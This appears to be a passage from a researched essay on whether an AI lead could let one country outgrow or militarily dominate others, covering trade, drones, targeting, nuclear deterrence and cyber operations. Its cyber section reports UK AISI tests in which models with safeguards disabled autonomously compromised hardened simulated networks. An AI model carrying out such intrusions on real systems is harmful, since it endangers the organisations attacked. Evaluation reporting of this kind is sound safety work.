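These calculations treat each country as if it developed alone. Countries that trade extensively grow together, so the trading bloc matters more than any one member. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the others traded among themselves, they would form the larger economy and outgrow an isolated United States. The United States could not easily bargain for a bigger share, because without a deal it would fall further behind. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else.

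A lead in AI might lift one country past half of world output. Davidson applies Britain's supposed eightfold rise to both China and the United States. A rise that large would take China from 20 percent of world output to two-thirds. With Maddison's estimate of a threefold rise, China would reach only 43 percent.

An alliance might already produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson lists the United States at about 25 percent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. These shares add up to 50.5 percent, so the alliance would lose its majority if Australia left.

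Such a thin majority also gives only a short lead. If a bloc with 51 percent of world output started at 3 percent growth, everyone else would be 1.4 years behind by the formula. If growth later levelled off at one doubling a year, the bloc would end up with about 72 percent of world output. A bloc that started with 55 percent would be more than seven years ahead and end up with over 99 percent. The outcome depends heavily on a few percentage points of starting share, which nobody can measure precisely because estimates vary with exchange rates and methods of comparing prices.

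Any bloc would also need some goods that it might not make. Without ASML's machines, for example, the United States would have to repeat decades of Dutch engineering before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. If the United States had produced most of the world's output before the cut, it would still do so afterward. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, compared with almost 48 years at today's pace. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved its lead.

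The losses might not be equal, though. If the United States had 60 percent of world output and lost two-thirds of its production while everyone else lost one-third, its share would fall to 43 percent. Large economies usually depend less on trade than small ones, which would help the leader, but a single missing machine or material can stop a whole industry.

### What the leader would have to keep from others

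Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Even an announcement can help followers. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power for each answer, which made similar models easier to build. A foreign company that buys a robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

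Ordinary business could spread technology even without theft. AI's cognitive work is worth most when combined with factories, materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build advanced robots with their existing machines. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation of robots.

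To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Each sale would benefit both companies but also teach Germany something about the technology, reducing America's future share of world output. Neither company would bear that loss, so neither would have a reason to refuse the sale. Davidson suggests two ways a government might come to block such sales. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to control the economy, or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

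The allies might worry about being excluded next. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no group starts excluding others. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the winners together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

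But an alliance has no common government, and the United States accounts for about half the output of the bloc Davidson lists. Once the rest of the world had fallen behind, the United States would be close to being able to outgrow its allies too. Europe and Japan would therefore have good reason to demand guarantees in advance, or to keep trading with China.

Poorer countries could fall behind without anyone excluding them. The blog ChatGDP models a world in which the richest economies automate nearly all tasks over 15 years, until they grow by 18 percent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path later, because a machine has to cost less than the worker it replaces:

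delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years and machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in a poor country, the delay is about ten years. In the model's central scenario, this leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. Their chance of catching up later depends on whether growth comes from ideas, which they can copy freely, or from expensive machines. The model's estimates for developing countries exclude China, and low wages could not explain a long delay in Germany. The model therefore gives good reason to expect a wider gap between rich and poor countries, but little reason to expect one rich country to outgrow the others.

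### Whether a lead of months would be enough

Some critics of Davidson's essay think other countries couldn't copy the leader's technology fast enough to keep up. People need months or years to take apart an unfamiliar product and learn to make it. If AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than it does now, the product would be obsolete by then, and a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's pace. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets. On this view, even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it was first by several months and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

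Davidson replies that the followers would have powerful AI too, either their own or the leader's, and could use it to copy faster. Companies that make hard-to-replace machines, such as ASML, could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the runner-up. But Davidson accepts that copying might be too slow if the gap in AI were large enough.

The disagreement depends largely on how quickly factories could multiply. The table shows how fast a country's output would have to double to match the rest of the world's during a lead of a given length, if output elsewhere stayed constant.

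| Starting share of world output | Growth needed | Doubling time with a six-month lead | Doubling time with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 times | 24 days | 3 months |
| 5% | 19 times | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| 20% (China) | 4 times | 3 months | 12 months |
| 25% (United States) | 3 times | 4 months | 15 months |

By the main estimates, an automated economy would double about once a year after a slower start. At that pace, no country could out-produce all the others within six months, and the United States or China might barely do so within two years. A small country would need machines that copied themselves within weeks. The critic who argues this case most strongly gives only a 5 to 50 percent probability that superintelligent AI could develop such machines in under three months.

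### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

A leading country could also take resources that nobody owns, above all the sunlight in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson treats this as a separate argument, because such resources could make a lead permanent even if they had not created it.

Suppose better technology had given the United States 90 percent of world output. Technology would eventually approach its limits, and other countries would catch up. But if the United States had meanwhile claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would keep that share even after other countries' technology was as good. Dividing space in proportion to output would not increase anyone's lead, since a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the energy. A lead would grow only if being somewhat ahead let a country claim almost all of the energy.

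The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a country with a head start in space industry might out-produce all the others. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun could power asteroid mines, which would supply material for more collectors. In the essay's model, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in the first four years. If one country invested $500 million, another that started four years later would need to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first country could also shade its rival's collectors by building closer to the Sun. According to the essay, no law forbids any of this.

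Nobody has built self-copying mines on Earth, let alone in space. The essay's estimate that surrounding the Sun with collectors would take 20 to 60 years is its author's own judgement. Commenters pointed out that machines able to copy themselves in space could also copy themselves on Earth, where countries would already be racing to use them.

Davidson replied that Earth has so much room for growth that one country might out-produce all the others before anyone expanded into space. Forethought estimates that people produce energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would multiply the energy supply by 100, or almost seven doublings. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would have a fourfold advantage before the world used that much energy.

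### What economic data and forecasts can test

The construction of data centres is AI's clearest effect on the American economy so far. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that it will require investment averaging about 3.6 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the railway, electricity or telecommunications booms required. Yet *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that it had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market.

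Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. Imported chips and computers add to the output of the countries that make them. Furman acknowledges in *What If?* that the true effect could be somewhat larger, because the Fed's model tends to show small responses.

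Fortune (2025) reported a much larger figure from Furman, that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure is the category's share of the growth in spending. It does not subtract imports or allow for what people would have bought and built without the boom, and Furman said at the time that the economy would probably still have grown.

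The import figures support the objection that no country is self-sufficient. The United States leads in AI but buys most of its data-centre equipment abroad, so ending trade soon would be very costly for it.

Furman's estimate does not test whether AGI would accelerate growth, because it leaves out productivity gains. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that those gains also appear small so far, and that most of the recent rise in American productivity growth began before generative AI spread. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. These findings are strong evidence that superexponential growth has not begun, but weak evidence about whether it will, because the feedback in Davidson's argument starts only once machines can replace most human labour, including physical work.

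Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, review estimates ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to models that predict explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth in world output above 30 percent a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) falls between these extremes, projecting a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year. It gets this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could do (19.9 percent) by the projected gain on those tasks (175 percent) and labour's share of costs (57 percent).

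Karger and colleagues also asked economists for forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year. In a rapid scenario where AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast for 2050 rose to only 3.5 percent. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that AI experts expected 5.3 percent growth by 2050 in the same scenario.

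The table shows how each rate would change the American share of world output if it lasted 25 years while the rest of the world grew 2.5 percent a year.

| American growth per year | Source of the rate | American share after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists' median forecast | 25% |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid scenario | 30% |
| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid scenario | 40% |
| 7% | Top of economists' 80 percent range, rapid scenario | 49% |
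| 18% | ChatGDP, full automation | 92% |

Even with 7 percent growth, the United States would end up with just under half of world output. The actual shares would probably be lower, because AI would speed up growth elsewhere too. If the economists are right, the United States will not out-produce the rest of the world by 2050, whether or not it keeps its technology secret.

The economists' stronger reasons are the slow adoption and the shortages of energy and chips they expect, both of which are already visible. Some also note that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth, but this is a weaker reason because none has had machines that could replace most workers. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Further progress in AI will therefore not settle this disagreement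 until companies have used the new systems for some time.

GDP could also understate the change. When an industry becomes far more productive, its prices fall, and it can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, now makes up less than 1 percent of American GDP. Forethought notes that physical production could therefore grow much faster than GDP. A country might multiply its output of steel, robots and weapons while its GDP grew at the modest rates economists expect. An early sign of Davidson's scenario would be one country doubling its production of robots, chips and power stations every year or two with hardly any additional workers.

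## Weapons development: from a better design to a stronger military

A country can out-produce its rivals and still lose a war if its forces have the wrong weapons or use them badly. AI can speed up much of the research and design of new weapons, but it helps less with flight tests, factories and training. The delay between a better design and a stronger military therefore depends on the weapon, and can be months for software, a few years for cheap drones in wartime, and well over a decade for large aircraft and ships. The wars in Ukraine and Iran suggest that the country with the best AI does not always get the most military use out of it.

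### From research to fielded force

The US Navy's effort to fly drones from aircraft carriers shows that a new kind of weapon can take years to reach production after the hardest research problem is solved. The Navy solved that problem in July 2013, when its experimental X-47B landed itself on a carrier. It then spent years debating what such a drone should do. It dropped its plans for one that could scout and strike, and in 2018 it hired Boeing to build the MQ-25, which refuels crewed jets in the air. A prototype flew in 2019 and refuelled a fighter in 2021. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) notes that the Navy's first carrier drones received approval for small-scale production only in May 2026, almost thirteen years after the X-47B's landing.

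| Stage | What AI can shorten | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Simulation, analysis and control software | Physical experiments |
| Design | Most of the engineering | Agreeing on what the weapon is for |
| Testing | Choosing the most informative trials | Flights, firings and sea trials |
| Production | Planning and finding faults | Building factories and obtaining parts |
| Training | Simulators and individual teaching | Exercises with whole units |
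| Doctrine (the agreed way of fighting) | War games and analysis of past battles | Evidence from combat, and senior officers' consent |

Suppose a large weapon needs five years of research and design, three of testing, four of production, and three of training and doctrine, or 15 years in all. If AI made research and design ten times faster, the total would fall to 10.5 years. Even if research and design were instant, the other stages would still take ten years. Rivals would also have time to respond, because test flights and shipyards are hard to hide.

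Cheap drones go through the same stages much faster. A weapon without a crew can be small and expendable, so a failed test costs little. In Ukraine, according to Ferguson, manufacturers work directly with combat units and product cycles last only weeks. Software has almost no production stage, since copying it takes seconds. A lead in AI should therefore improve cyber operations first, then cheap drones, and finally large ships and aircraft.

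### Why inventing a technology is not enough

The Navy chose a refuelling drone over a strike drone partly because a strike drone would have cost some of its members status. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses adoption capacity theory to argue that the effect of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational upheaval it takes to adopt. Expensive technologies with only military uses, such as stealth, spread slowly, while those that companies also want spread fast. Armed forces also resist changes that threaten their main task or their most powerful members.

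Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it also had the world's best battleship fleet, and its navy wanted carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare. In 1940 the British and French had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft just as Germany did, but Germany had worked out how to use them together. Copying a method that already works can be hard too. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

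The theory helps explain which kinds of AI the American forces adopted first. Software that searches drone video for objects helps analysts without threatening any powerful group, while a drone that bombs targets competes with fighter pilots, who dominate the US Air Force. Horowitz attributes the failure to fund the X-47B to bureaucratic resistance, and warns that the choice of the MQ-25 could prove to be an early sign of American decline.

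How long an AI lead lasts would depend on where the useful systems come from. If armed forces can adapt commercial AI, many countries will soon have it, and the gap between strong and weaker militaries will narrow. If the most valuable systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian equivalent, the first country to field them could keep its advantage for longer. Horowitz also thought expensive computing power could keep the best AI in the hands of the richest countries and companies.

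The theory is hard to use for predicting winners because, as Horowitz partly acknowledges, it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. Some weapons also require little adaptation by the military. For example, the United States dropped the atomic bomb from a modified version of a bomber it already had. The article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. More general AI could make adoption easier by writing training courses, running war games and advising commanders, though it could not make an air force run by pilots buy fewer crewed aircraft.

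### When more investment helps the attacker

AI could also change the value of a lead by letting both sides greatly expand what they already do. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines whether attack gets easier or harder when both sides increase their investment equally. In its models of invasions and of some cyberattacks, equal increases help the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

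Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a front, each with room for one division, and loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. If each side has two divisions, the defender puts a fifth of a division at each point because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker sends a full division to each of two points, loses two-fifths of each, and breaks through with the rest. If each side has five divisions, the defender has half a division at each point, and the attacker loses everything it sends.

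Software works similarly. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not found and fixed. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and the two search independently, then on average:

flaws the attacker can use = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
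| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the danger rises until each side finds half of them, then falls as they find more. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender however many they find.

The same formula shows how much a lead in finding flaws matters. Suppose one country can find 50 of the 100 flaws in any system and its rival can find only 10. The leader can use 45 flaws against the rival, and the rival can use 5 against the leader, so finding five times as many flaws gives the leader nine times as many to exploit. This assumes that the two countries run different software. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme exploited four unknown flaws in Windows, which Americans also use, so fixing those flaws for Americans would have protected Iran too.

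Some kinds of attack don't become harder as both sides spend more. If an interceptor stops an incoming missile 80 percent of the time and each side fires ten, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, twenty get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the sky to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but there is too little evidence to say.

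### Drones in Ukraine and Iran

Ferguson writes that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. Many of these figures come from Ukrainian commanders, who have reason to publicise success. In the Black Sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats that sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions.

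It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an October 2025 interview that people still controlled most drones in Ukraine remotely and that the drones did not work together as a swarm. Ferguson, writing eight months later, describes defensive "drone walls" increasingly controlled by AI and targeting that relies heavily on AI. Some of the difference may reflect rapid change, but Ferguson also uses the war to argue for a large Western drone programme.

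Drones have so far tended to help the defender. Scharre says front lines have become more static partly because drones overhead reveal any force gathering for an attack. That removes the surprise the attacker depends on in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model.

Ukraine has built a larger drone force than the United States, although it has no leading AI laboratory and the United States has several. Ferguson reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon planned to raise production to 300,000 military drones by 2027, a number Ukraine makes in two to four weeks. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces still relied on expensive crewed systems and on missiles that cost millions of dollars each. Ferguson calls the result a stalemate that amounted to a strategic victory for Iran. He argues that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have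 destroyed most of Iran's military assets and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

That claim is hard to test. Iran needed only to survive and threaten shipping, which is easier than disarming a large country, and no military has yet used drones the way Ferguson proposes. But the war shows that a lead in AI models gives a country little help with drones if it has not bought them or trained people to use them.

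The Pentagon is now trying to fix this with an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026. The command will develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services and is due to open late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A four-star officer will lead it, and it is meant to address a purchasing system too slow for the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months after the proposal, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

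Horowitz's theory gives some reason to expect a separate command to help, because officers could build careers there without competing against pilots and ship captains. But the headquarters alone will take at least a year to open, and products in Ukraine go through many cycles in that time.

### Whether drones favour China

Some observers concluded from the Iran war that drones favour small countries over great powers. Scharre partly agrees, at least on cost. Ferguson rejects the idea and expects early drone warfare to give way to enormous forces controlled by AI in large data centres, much as a few giant companies came to dominate the internet.

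In that kind of war, Ferguson thinks, non-nuclear power would depend on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, data for training military AI, and the political ability to change old institutions. He considers China the most obvious beneficiary. It dominates drone manufacturing, leads in software for controlling swarms, and has fewer old weapons programmes to protect. The same industrial base would help it build military robots. Western Europe and Russia would be the clear losers, Europe because its drone industry is weak and its forces are outdated, and Russia because so many of its skilled people have left.

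China's main weakness is a shortage of combat data, because it has not fought a war since 1979. Ferguson doubts that the data it gets from Russia, Iran and its own cyber operations can match what Ukraine or the United States has. This fits Reed's argument that AI improves mainly at tasks it can practise.

The case for China is strongest on manufacturing. Ferguson expects Chinese firms to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026 and Ukraine to make about 10 million, but the Chinese figure appears to rest on statistics about DJI, which sells mostly to civilians. On AI, Ferguson describes China as approaching parity, but the United States still has five to nine times as much computing power. That advantage might matter a great deal if data centres controlled the drones.

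The claim about institutions is the weakest. Having fewer old programmes does not prove that an army can adapt, and no recent war has tested whether China's can. Horowitz noted in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent at them. Geography could help either side. Cheap short-range drones would help China fight near its own coast, which American forces would have to cross an ocean to reach, but they would also help Taiwan stop an invasion fleet.

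### Targeting and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon has had more success using AI to choose targets. It began Project Maven in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. The software company Palantir later developed it into a system that combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers select and assign targets. In 2024 the researcher Emelia Probasco reported that a US Army corps using Maven could do its targeting work with about 20 people, compared with about 2,000 for the same work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

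In the war on Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of at least one every 87 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show how carefully people checked each target. Planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and a large staff can work on many at once.

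One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports cited by Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

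The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software recommended the school, repeated an old database entry or had no role. The database and the software could also both have contributed. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, faster software will pass the error on sooner, and the officer at the last step, under pressure to keep up, may not question it.

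The war also shows that fast targeting has limits as a source of power. American forces hit many targets quickly, but by Ferguson's account they could not find enough of Iran's mobile launchers, boats and drones to win.

### The "battlefield singularity"

If machines keep speeding up combat, it may reach what Scharre calls a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting moves too fast for humans to respond and they have to leave the decisions to machines. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. Scharre imagines machine control expanding from such narrow uses to an entire front, with thousands of drones on each side finding targets and reacting to one another. Commanders would be able to change the drones' general instructions but not to direct the fighting as it happened.

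Armed forces might reach this point without wanting to. If one side accepted worse decisions in return for faster ones and began to win, its opponent would have to speed up too. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have caused sudden market crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but there is no equivalent way to pause a war.

Scharre expects the change to take several decades. Physical warfare depends on supplies and transport as well as decisions, and commanders are cautious because they cannot be sure what works until they fight. AI also accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. For these reasons, Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition" to "arms race" for the rivalry between the United States and China.

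This forecast predates the AI progress of 2026, but most of the reasons behind it concern armies and logistics, which have changed much less than AI models. War is the most likely cause of a shorter timeline. Ukraine adopted drones on a huge scale within a few years because it would otherwise have been defeated, and a war between great powers could put similar pressure on both sides to remove people from decisions.

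### Cyber operations

Scharre expects AI to change cyberwarfare fastest, since it already happens inside computers. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

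*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test on a network that AISI and its partners spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

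The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one standard protection was also off for technical reasons (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and the models had to gain control of only part of it. They did not have to cause lasting damage or stay hidden for months.

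Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. For the balance of power, the jump from no successes to complete success on AISI's network may matter more than the average gain. A target that is safe from one generation of models can be vulnerable to the next, so a one-generation lead could be decisive against that target while it lasts.

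Defenders are using AI too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that AI was helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice every organisation must also install the fix. The NCSC's David Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). When Chismon wrote in September, officials had not seen attacks rise in step with the record number of fixes. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, all of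 which exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

The early harm has been to organisations that neglect basic security. Wealthy states can protect their most important networks better than these organisations do, and an attack on a military network must also work at the right moment and disable something that matters. AISI's result makes Mitre's cyber wonder weapon more plausible, but there is no public evidence that any country has one.

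### How quickly a lead in AI has become a lead in force

Maven took almost nine years to go from a video-analysis project to a central part of a major air campaign, even though it was software, had strong support and threatened few careers. Ukraine made drones central to the fighting in only about two years of full-scale war, but it had no lead in AI. In AISI's tests, models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one in about seven months. Those tests measure what a model can do, not what an armed force has ready to use. Armed forces keep their cyber capabilities secret, so outsiders could easily underestimate them.

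Based on this record, a six-month lead in AI could bring a real advantage in cyber operations if the government already had access to the model and people ready to use it. It would do little for drones and almost nothing for ships or aircraft before rivals caught up. A lead of two or three years could also matter for drones, but only for a country able to make them by the million, which the United States cannot yet do.

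## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country cannot safely invade a rival that can destroy its cities in return, however good its drones and software are. Nuclear deterrence therefore limits what any military lead can achieve, and AI could remove that limit only by helping a country destroy, block or disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Some writers expect superintelligence to do so within a few years of its arrival. Several nuclear scholars doubt it, because the attacker would have to stop almost every weapon at once, on the first attempt, against an opponent working hard to prevent it. But a rival might fear such an attack and act on that fear even if the attack could never succeed.

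### What a second strike protects

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, depends less on how many weapons a state has than on how many would survive. The United States spreads its weapons among missile silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could hardly claim victory.

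In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons affect the balance of power. Before they existed, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population. Now a nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities even if it is losing the war. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population, 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. It would be nearly helpless against a determined great power without nuclear weapons or a strong ally, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still has not persuaded it to disarm.

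Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Deterrence therefore protects a government's survival and core territory much better than it protects a disputed border or a distant ally. A country with a large AI lead could still take a lot from a nuclear rival. But even if it produced most of the world's goods, it could not safely conquer that rival.

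Anyone who claims that AI would bring military dominance over a nuclear power must explain what would happen to that power's nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats overcoming nuclear deterrence as a condition of any decisive military advantage. It adds that the leap in capability would have to be very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up or interfere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others in many ways while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence and leave rivals at the leader's mercy, resembles a decisive strategic advantage.

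### The case that superintelligence would break deterrence

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argues that if billions of AI systems doing research compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had.

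On this view, better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from within, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, or perhaps a lead of only months if the intelligence explosion is fast. He accepts that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow this down.

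Neither of Aschenbrenner's historical examples tests the nuclear part of the claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the other example, Iran attacked Israel with about 300 missiles in 2024, and Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of them. The remaining 1 percent would be about three missiles, which would do limited damage with ordinary explosives but could destroy three cities with nuclear warheads.

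Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious and write mostly about what AI "might" do. They describe a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, AI that could pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that would stop any retaliation. They also mention a "fog of war machine" that would generate elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy. They expect some of superintelligence's most dangerous products to be impossible to foresee, because it would speed up all later military research.

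The three main ways AI could undo nuclear deterrence would reinforce one another. AI could find weapons by combining faint signals from many sensors, a cyberattack on command systems could delay the order to retaliate while the attacker destroyed those weapons, and missile defence could intercept the few that survived and were launched. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that believers in dominance also argue that automated AI research would make the leader impossible to catch. That could be true even if AI did not undo deterrence.

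Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more specific argument based on cost. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country can then stay ahead of its rival's defenses by building more missiles, even if it spends much less. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork. If only one country had this advantage, it could afford so many sensors and interceptors that the other could not keep up by building more missiles.

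In Pimpale's example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would not be enough, because the interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold saving is hard to derive from the accounts Pimpale cites from two American rocket companies. Research takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration about 22 percent. If both became free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making and launching the rockets more cheaply. Pimpale answers that much of the price of a component is itself engineering and testing. Some devices that measure which way a satellite is facing cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Costs could therefore fall a long way,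 but only if AI transformed the suppliers as well.

### Fearon's reply

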